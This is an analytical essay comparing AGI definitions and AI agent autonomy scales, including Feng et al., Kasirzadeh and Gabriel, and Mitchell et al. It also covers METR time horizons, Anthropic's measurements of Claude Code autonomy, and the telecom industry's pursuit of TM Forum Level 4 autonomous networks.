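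The first of the two remaining traps, "generality debt," is postponing hard decisions about what a tool is for because it will supposedly do everything. The second, "normalized exclusion," is leaving out experts from other fields and the people the technology affects. In discussing exclusion, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. They doubt that a focus on profit will lead to the most useful products, especially for minority groups. They recommend that AI researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them.

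Much of this is convincing as a description of AI research, but it is harder to tell how much the goal of AGI contributes to the traps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also chase scores on benchmarks that have nothing to do with AGI. They don't compare fields or laboratories that have AGI as a goal with similar ones that don't, so their claim that AGI makes the traps worse is plausible but not backed by measurement.

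They take seriously the opposing view that a clearer account of AGI, with levels tied to specific risks, could avoid some of the traps. They use Morris and colleagues as an example of this view. They reply that even a careful definition can't remove the hype attached to the word, and that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals. But they concede that they can't rule out improvements that keep AGI as a goal.

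The best case for shared levels is that they help people prepare. Safety researchers have to work on protections before they have clear evidence of the danger, and they need a way to say what they are preparing for. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Exceptional AGI, Level 4 from Morris and colleagues, for this purpose. The plan covers agents, reasoning and some recursive improvement, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. Because the plan has a stated scope, a critic can see that somebody still needs to plan for Level 5.

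Forecasters need shared definitions too. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which experts gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, the full automation of labour reached even odds only in 2116. The two forecasts are 69 years apart, though most readers would take them to describe nearly the same event. A forecast of "AGI" that doesn't define the term could mean either, so it is of little use for planning.

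This supports precise milestones more than it supports AGI as a goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also ask for precision. DeepMind's use of Level 4 requires only the performance table, so safety planners can share a milestone without ranking levels of autonomy. A specific goal can still be ambitious, however. "An automated AI researcher by March 2028" is much more specific than "AGI", but it could lead to at least as much autonomy.

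### Scoring abilities without autonomy stages

Several newer definitions leave out autonomy stages. The best known, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

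GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience. Both models are now old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

Adding the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get nine points from those two abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero would have made its total zero. Multiplying seems too harsh, but it shows how much of the "progress" from 27 to 57 depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead and recommend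 publishing all ten scores.

The ten abilities don't include working without supervision, so an AI could score 100 while a person approves everything it does. Hendrycks and colleagues define some kinds of autonomous AI separately, including "Self-Sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and keep itself going indefinitely, and "Recursive AI", which can, without human input, do all the research needed to build a better AI. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A laboratory could therefore aim for AGI, by this definition, without aiming for either of them.

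DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention and learning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. An evaluator gives the same private tests to an AI and a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then works out what share of the people the AI beats on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

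Two such profiles often can't be ranked overall, for the same reason that systems with a separate level of automation for each function can't. The comparison group has also changed. In 2023, "Competent" meant matching the median person with the relevant skill, but the new median is for educated adults in general, which will be easier to reach for many tasks.

Burnell and colleagues hope their framework will be a "practical roadmap" toward better evaluation. They distinguish what an AI can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and they want separate tests of any system that a company plans to deploy. A hospital could use these tests to decide how much supervision a system needs, which a high reasoning score alone would not determine.

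*From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes furthest in reducing progress to capability. It bases the idea on a score proposed by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's performance on every task that a computer could in principle present:

score of agent π = sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance on task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks therefore count for more, and a 3-bit task has 128 times the weight of a 10-bit one. Nobody can calculate the full score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would also say that the choice of what to count is not neutral.

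The formula assumes an agent that chooses its own actions, though it has no stages of autonomy. If a person had to approve each action, anyone using the formula would have to treat that person as part of either the agent or the task. *From AGI to ASI* also separates advances in AI from the progress of society, which it describes as people pushing against one another until they reach a temporary balance.

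Some recent proposals have dropped autonomy, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) keeps it. Named after a scale that ranks civilisations by energy use, it has five levels, from AAI-0 for software that follows a fixed script to AAI-4 for "Full AGI". To reach AAI-2, a system must improve in at least one area for seven days in a row and must revise itself in a way that leaves a record an auditor can check. If a laboratory forbade its system to alter itself, the system could not get past AAI-1, however capable it was, until the laboratory lifted the ban.

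## What do agent autonomy scales measure, and do their authors rank the levels?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on the distinction between what an AI agent can do and what it is allowed to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose the level regardless of what the agent can do or where it works.

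They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends a lot on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has plenty of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking its results. Giving it a web browser and a code editor would increase its agency, but it would have less autonomy if it kept stopping to ask for feedback.

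### One request at five levels

To show that the level is a choice, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role from one level to the next. The agent always has the same AI model, tools and computer, and the user always wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | How the user keeps control |
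| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and completes lines of code | By doing the work and deciding when the agent acts |
| 2, Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data | By editing the agent's work or taking it over |
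| 3, Consultant | The agent does the research, but asks which topics to explore further and checks its references with the user | By commenting, asking for changes or pausing the agent, though perhaps not by taking over |
| 4, Approver | The agent chooses the data and the report's format, then asks the user for any passwords it needs and for a yes or no on the format | By approving or refusing, and by listing in advance what needs approval |
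| 5, Observer | The agent plans, analyses, rewrites and delivers a finished report | By reading the activity log and, in an emergency, switching the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. A Level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a Level 4 agent has already chosen bullet points and only asks the user to confirm.

Feng and colleagues describe their account as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but this only means that they don't present the five sketches as the best way to build each kind of agent. They do suggest when to use particular levels. They recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and Level 2 for someone learning a language, because an agent that does all the translating leaves the learner with no practice. They recommend Level 4 for work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm.

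For Level 5, they ask why anyone should build such an agent, since the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest it might be justified if the material is so complex that a user who intervened would make the result worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. They conclude that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". Their levels have an order, but a developer who follows their advice would need a special reason to build a Level 5 agent.

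Their proposed test fits less well with the idea that autonomy is a design decision. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help from a user. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is rated Level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator lets the user approve the agent's actions, then give advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

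Suppose the threshold is 80% and a developer builds two agents that never consult anyone. One scores 90% and the other 60%. Both are Level 5 by definition, since neither gives the user a way to get involved. But only the first passes. The second can't use help in later rounds, so it never gets a level. The test therefore measures ability as well as design. This matters because Feng and colleagues also want outside bodies to issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy, and such a certificate has to record what the developer built.

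### The driving levels, adapted to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's driving levels to AI agents in general. They call whoever directs the agent its principal, and their levels run from A.0 to A.5:

| Level | What the agent does without its principal |
| --- | --- |
| A.0, none | Nothing; it acts only as the principal dictates |
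| A.1, restricted | A single task |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| A.5, full | All tasks, with no oversight or control |

The driving levels divide up one familiar job, but an agent has no fixed list of tasks, so it is hard to say when it performs most of them. The scale also combines the number of tasks with the amount of oversight, and these can vary independently. A thermostat seems to fit A.1 because it performs a single task, but it also seems to fit A.5 because it performs its only task unsupervised.

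Unlike SAE's committee, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an opinion about merit. They think autonomy can save a great deal of human labour, but only by weakening oversight. Although their scale copies the form of the driving levels, they write that full autonomy is "not a desirable goal" because the principal loses control. They make an exception only for a system that is robustly aligned and has limited capabilities and wholly contained effects.

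They also treat autonomy as only one of four dimensions. The others are efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. They rate four systems on all of them:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
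| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can only play Go. Supervising them equally would be a mistake, so the amount of supervision shouldn't depend on autonomy level alone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take an agent's efficacy rating from a grid, and the ratings in the grid equal the sum of two scores. An agent that can affect its environment gets 1, 2 or 3 points for how much it can change, plus 0 if the environment is simulated, 1 if the agent affects it through people, or 2 if it is physical. Complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as a slight effect on physical objects. Adding the points is a problem because it treats ordinal steps as equal in size. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do say that the grid is only initial guidance and that the weights may need to change.

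### Reading autonomy from the code

Watching an agent run is expensive and can be risky, so Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried reading its orchestration code instead. This code passes messages between the AI model, its tools and the user. They studied applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents.

They rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Many of the ratings depend on a setting. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks a person after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer that keeps it from altering the rest.

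Three researchers rated ten applications. The pilot's agreed ratings were:

| Attribute | What "higher" means | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the local machine | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents can interact without limit | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
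| Human in the loop | Agents never consult the user | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | There are no logs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last column corrects the raters' agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Across all the attributes, kappa was 0.64. If chance agreement were 40%, the raters would have agreed about 78% of the time. For actions, kappa was 0.30, which would mean only 58% agreement under the same assumption. Actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do.

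Cihon and colleagues don't combine the five ratings into one, and the results suggest that they were right not to. For example, neither of the applications GPT-Academic and Composio is more autonomous overall. GPT-Academic always consults its user but puts no limit on how long its agents can interact, while Composio never consults its user but its agents follow a fixed sequence.

Agents can be hard to rank even on a single attribute. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several ways to find information. They think the answer may depend on what the actions are. They want to measure autonomy to assess risk and assign responsibility, and they don't present a higher rating as an achievement.

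They also found that most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings. More than 2,300 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depended on AutoGen at the time, so whoever chose those defaults may have influenced agents' autonomy more than anyone who published a scale. This is a guess based on ten applications, but it would be easy to check because the code is public.

### A scale with a top level to avoid

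Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a scale to argue against building what is at the top of it. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they order systems by how far the model, rather than a person, controls what a program does:

| Type of system | What the model controls | What people control |
| --- | --- | --- |
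| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

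Mitchell and colleagues mark the levels with stars, although they want nobody to build the top level. The choice is odd because more stars usually mean better quality, as in hotel ratings.

They examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can help with more things, but many risks grow too. A mistake by a model acting as a router sends one request down the wrong path, whereas each mistake in a multi-step agent can cause others. If every step has a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrects the errors, an agent has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

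Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write their own code because of the security risk. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, and they think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

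According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope it will help people understand human intelligence, make up for human irrationality, or lead to AGI that could tackle climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI. That seems fair, since it is hard to see why ending hunger would require giving up all control.

A better reply is that the scale measures the wrong thing. How dangerous an agent is depends on what it can damage and whether anyone can stop it, and we can't determine either from the fact that it writes code. A coding agent on an isolated machine can ruin only what is on that machine. A router is near the bottom of the scale, but it could be catastrophic if one of its two paths launched a missile. In Mitchell and colleagues' own historical example, American warning computers falsely reported more than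 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles in 1980, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example is a good argument for human checks, but it also shows that computers can be dangerous without writing their own code.

Mitchell and colleagues could respond that their text defines full autonomy more narrowly than their table does. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", and an isolated machine is a predefined constraint. Read this way, their position is close to those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and Feng and colleagues, who make exceptions for contained systems. The remaining disagreement is over whether containment will hold, which Mitchell and colleagues have reason to doubt. But a rule based on constraints needs a scale that records constraints, and theirs records only who controls the program.

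### Is anything at the top?

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, notes that taxonomies include fully autonomous agents although none is in operation yet. It reproduces three scales with such a level, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Feng and colleagues, and Morris and colleagues.

Whether the top level is really empty depends on the scale. Take a coding agent that writes and runs its own code but asks the user before every command. It would fall roughly here:

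| Scale | What it orders | Where the coding agent falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Low, because it has to ask before each action |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | In the middle, as a consultant or collaborator |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Number of tasks and amount of oversight | A.2, because the user has to stay engaged |
| Cihon and colleagues | Five features of the code | Highest for actions, lowest for human involvement |
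| Mitchell and colleagues | Control over the program | At the top, going by their table |

Fully autonomous agents were already common in early 2025 under Mitchell and colleagues' table, since eight of the ten AutoGen applications allowed a model to run any code. Level A.5, by contrast, has no agents and may never have any, because no agent performs "all tasks".

A purely descriptive taxonomy wouldn't need a level that no existing system has reached. Mitchell and colleagues include one because they want to prevent such systems from being built, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include one because they want regulators to prepare for them. Both need a name for these systems before they exist, and a company that wanted to build them could use the same name.

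### Time horizons measure capability

Researchers sometimes treat the length of the tasks an agent can finish as a measure of its autonomy. In an appendix, Cihon and colleagues line up the driving levels with tests from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They place tasks of a few minutes beside Level 1 and tasks of weeks or months beside Level 5.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced to express what AI can do in human terms. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its simplest form, the calculation fits a curve like this one:

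chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 5 hours has an 83% chance of success on a 1-hour task and a 25% chance on a 15-hour task.

METR's November 2026 update covers public models' abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

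A time horizon in hours needs careful interpretation, even though it looks more precise than a level. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

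The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 5-hour horizon could then be anything from about 2 to nearly 12 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

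These time horizons don't measure how much autonomy a model is allowed. The hours are how long a person would need for the tasks, and the model may finish much sooner. Nobody helps the model during the tests, and its mistakes have no consequences outside them. A company can give its staff a model with a very long horizon and still require it to ask permission before opening a file.

### How much independence people grant

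Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies what people allow agents to do by observing how they use them. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software. It analysed millions of interactions, using Claude to classify them so that its researchers didn't read the conversations. For Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and measure each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. For other companies' agents built on Claude, it could see only single actions, and it sampled almost a million.

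| What Anthropic measured in Claude Code | Before, or for newer users | After, or for experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |
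| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

The first row covers about one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users used the agent differently. The earlier increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model, so greater capability probably doesn't fully explain it.

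Experienced users auto-approve more than beginners do, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. No level on Feng and colleagues' scale fits these experienced users well. An approver waits for the agent to ask, and an observer can only switch it off, but these users can redirect it at any moment without being asked.

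Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches.

Among the individual actions that Anthropic sampled, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of actions in complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests.

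The increase in automatic approval is the most relevant result here, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have wanted to give it more independence from the start and taken a while to change the setting. Also, people who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on the tool than people who gave up after 20. If keener users always used automatic approval more, the average would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

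Still, some people probably do grant an agent more autonomy as they learn what it can do, and they don't need a scale for that. Anthropic cites several of the scales in a footnote as helpful background, but it measured a setting and a duration, and it gives no sign that users were trying to reach a level. If autonomy rises this way among people who have probably never heard of the scales, a rise in autonomy after someone publishes a scale is weak evidence that the scale caused it.

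People also kept control of much of their work with AI. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study its usage data from April and May 2026, with about 250,000 conversations for each. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output. Over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, so people can apparently delegate important tasks and still make the decisions themselves.

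Anthropic's autonomy study doesn't rank levels, but some of its language treats more autonomy as the natural next step. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours with Claude Code's longest turns, which last about 42 minutes. The study cautions that the figures aren't directly comparable, because one is human working time and the other is the agent's running time. Even so, it concludes that there is a "deployment overhang" and that the freedom people give models "lags behind what they can handle". "Lags" implies that users should catch up, but a user who wants to see each change before it goes into the code may have decided that this is the right amount of autonomy for the job. Feng and colleagues want developers to make that choice deliberately.

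## What happens when an industry makes a level its target?

In September 2023, five telephone companies (AIS, China Mobile, MTN, Orange and Telefónica) committed to "level 4 autonomous networks by 2025" (TM Forum, 2023). TM Forum, an alliance of network operators and their suppliers, had written the levels itself. By November 2024, fourteen operators had announced plans to reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025, according to *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, 2024).

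An autonomous network would notice its own faults, work out the cause, choose a remedy and apply it. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) sets out who does each part of this at each level:

| Level | Carrying out | Noticing | Analysing | Deciding | Setting the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | Person | Person | Person |
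| 2, partial | System | Both | Both | Person | Person |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Both | Both | Person |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

TM Forum's levels share the names "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" with the driving levels, but they have a different purpose. TM Forum started its project in 2019 both to define autonomous networks and to explain how to achieve them. Its scoring method, *IG1252 Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology 1.0.0* (2021), is part of a "maturity model", a scheme whose users are supposed to move up. TM Forum's *Where are operators on the path to truly autonomous networks?* tells operators that they "will need to reach level 4". Operators who treat these levels as steps are therefore using them as intended. If a description turned into a goal here, it happened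 when telecom engineers borrowed the form of the driving levels.

The target is below the top level, Level 5. TM Forum expects some operators to stop short of Level 5 because they may not want to exclude people completely, but Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that Google Fiber hoped to reach it in its backbone network by the end of 2025.

### What Level 4 requires

At Level 4, a person still helps set the objective and software does the rest, but only in "select scenarios". A scenario is one process in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio equipment that connects to people's phones. The blueprint's targets for these scenarios are complete automation of the control centre's work and no more than one technician visit for on-site work. Operators are to start with 20 scenarios between 2025 and 2027 and take on more complex ones by 2030.

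China Mobile calls its version a "lights-out factory". The steps in its maintenance work were already partly automated, but people passed the work from one step to the next. The company wants to automate every step and the handovers between them.

In June 2026 NBN, which runs Australia's broadband network, earned the country's first Level 4 validation, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). The validation covers a weather condition in which the atmosphere bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it, with nobody intervening in the standard procedure. This automation is useful, but it covers only one job on one kind of connection.

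### How an operator earns a number

Operators first scored themselves with a questionnaire. One question in the blueprint is whether the system collects data automatically when a radio fault occurs. The answers, from best to worst, are that it does, that it does so using rules people wrote, that people choose which data to collect, and that people do the collecting. A similar question covers filtering out false alarms. Answers score higher the less people do, so an operator can lose marks for having an engineer write the rules, even if the rules work perfectly.

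Two dozen operators tried the questionnaire in 2024. Their average score for handling faults was 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core network, which TM Forum called relatively low given that some of them had promised Level 4 by 2025. (The decimals treat the gaps between levels as equal.)

TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* reports that Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, predicted at a class on assessment that, without outside review, every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025. He also asked what the point of a Level 4 capability would be if it cost too much or nobody wanted to use it.

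TM Forum launched outside validation in June 2025. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) explains that a trained evaluator scores the operator and TM Forum then has the result audited. This should catch some exaggeration, but the audit starts from the same questionnaire. TM Forum's March 2026 progress report found the questionnaire too subjective and too general, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. That month TM Forum also agreed with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to let Chinese operators validate Level 4 in live networks. Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026) describes the partnership as the first of its kind.

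### Did they reach Level 4?

Telefónica's Brazilian company, Vivo, had reached Level 4 in one process, planning and building its transmission network, by 2025, according to CCS Insight's *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025* (2025). But in August 2026 the group as a whole was still "working towards the introduction" of Level 4, according to Le Maistre's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026).

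TM Forum preferred the narrow reading. In *DTW Ignite 2025 advances composable, autonomous and AI-driven telco transformation* (2025), it declared that Level 4 had gone from "stretch target" to reality. A year later it reported 40 validations for 17 operators, a little over two each on average, while the first phase of the blueprint has 20 scenarios. It awarded more than 35 further validations in November 2026, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026).

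Counts of whole networks are much lower. In TM Forum's survey of 80 companies, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* found that only 6% of operators ran highly autonomous networks, while Bain found that 20% reported Level 4 or 5 in selected areas. These two figures are compatible, since a single area is easier to automate than a whole network. TM Forum's view that most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 is harder to reconcile with an Accenture study, cited by Fierce Network, that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Either the two looked at very different companies or they defined the levels differently.

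The date has moved too. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% of operators now aim for Level 4 or above by 2030. An operator that validates a single scenario by then could claim to have met the target.

### What the operators gained

China Mobile reports the largest benefits. It says reaching Level 4 in its control centres cut staff time on back-office maintenance by more than 30% and the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% and repair times by 6%.

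These are real improvements if the figures are right, but they don't establish that Level 4 caused them. China Mobile had already reported 80% fewer major faults and savings of 3,200 person-years of labour in 2023, when it rated itself at Level 3.2. Nobody has compared operators that aimed for Level 4 with similar ones that automated whatever seemed worth automating. Some of the claimed benefits are also only loosely connected to autonomy. For example, China Telecom lists a rise in its return on equity from 6.41% to 6.93%, which depends on everything else the company did that year.

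TM Forum acknowledges in *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* that the link between autonomy and measurable business outcomes is "fragile". Lam (2026) writes in *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* that many operators also have trials that look good in controlled conditions but can't move to live networks.

### Who promoted the scale

Suppliers had an obvious interest in the target. If most operators are a level or two short of it, suppliers can sell them what they need to get there. TM Forum's *DTW23 Ignite* (2023) lists the first 30 signatories of the manifesto behind the pledges, and 17 of them were suppliers or consultants, including Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and IBM.

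Huawei seems to have been the most active company. The 2024 blueprint credits 17 Huawei employees, more than from any other company, and several of its diagrams contain the embedded text "Huawei Confidential". Huawei and its rival ZTE also sponsored TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Implementation Guide*. In November 2026 Huawei was promoting Level 4 for large-scale commercial use, according to Developing Telecoms' *Huawei accelerates large-scale commercial deployment of AN Level 4* (2026).

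IBM trains its staff as evaluators and surveys the industry's progress. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* also lists it among the suppliers to the validated operators. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but an operator might want an evaluator whose employer isn't also a potential supplier.

But the scale is more than a sales device. Operators wrote much of the blueprint, and they have their own reason to want automation, because a large network produces more alarms in a day than control room staff can read.

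### Did the target change what operators built?

The telecom case has better evidence than the driving case that at least some engineers worked from the level, because TM Forum makes the level part of the design process. Operators score a scenario, then list the gaps between the score and their goal, turn the gaps into requirements for suppliers, and test the result. In September 2024 TM Forum started trial projects in which teams design systems to close the gap to Level 4 and then verify that they have reached it.

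Telecom operators might have built much the same systems without a target level. Cutting costs is a primary motive for autonomy in TM Forum's research, and operators employ many people to read alarms. The target is more likely to have affected the last steps of automation. Suppose a system diagnoses a fault, proposes a remedy and waits ten seconds for an engineer to approve it. If the engineer nearly always approves, removing this step saves little money but may raise the score to 4. An operator that has pledged to reach Level 4 therefore has an extra reason to remove it. This effect is plausible, but no operator has published records of such a decision.

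Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer for exceptional cases. Pearce (2026) reports in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that others were asking how much freedom they could safely give an AI agent if they couldn't prove what it had done or whether it had kept within its limits. A Level 4 score for automation doesn't measure how much freedom is safe.

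### The programmers' dark factory

Programmers have adopted the image of the unlit factory too. Dan Shapiro, chief executive of Glowforge, published a scale for AI-assisted programming in January 2026. It starts at Level 0 with "spicy autocomplete", where the AI suggests the next line and the programmer accepts or rejects it. It ends at Level 5 with a "dark factory", where no person reads the code. According to the notes in *Levels of Autonomy (Shapiro)*, a Level 3 programmer reviews code written mostly by AI, and a Level 4 programmer delegates as much as possible and looks at the results more than the code.

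Shapiro (2026), in *The Five Levels*, presents the scale as something he observed. He says he saw dozens of companies struggling to use AI for programming, and that "each one has moved through five clear tiers of automation". Since they were still struggling, he can't mean that all of them had reached the last tier. He credits the idea to NHTSA's 2013 driving levels. His scale had a direction from the start, but observing that companies moved in that direction doesn't show that others should.

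Some readers took the scale as a forecast anyway. Grafham, who wrote a commentary on it, calls it "a clear map of where the industry is heading". But Grafham also points out that it measures how a developer works with AI, not how powerful the AI is.

The dark factory, Shapiro's Level 5, already has promoters. The notes on Shapiro's levels come from a talk that used them as a framework for discussing software factories, although the speaker apparently put most of his own projects at Level 4. MindStudio, a software company, explains how to build a dark factory in which a request can start the agents automatically. It recommends this for limited, testable projects such as games and internal tools, but considers it experimental for complex code where mistakes are serious. That seems sensible, because anyone can test a game by playing it, while a bank might not discover a mistake in its payment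 software until the money had gone. These examples show interest in Level 5, which is weaker than a company's commitment to reach it by a set date.

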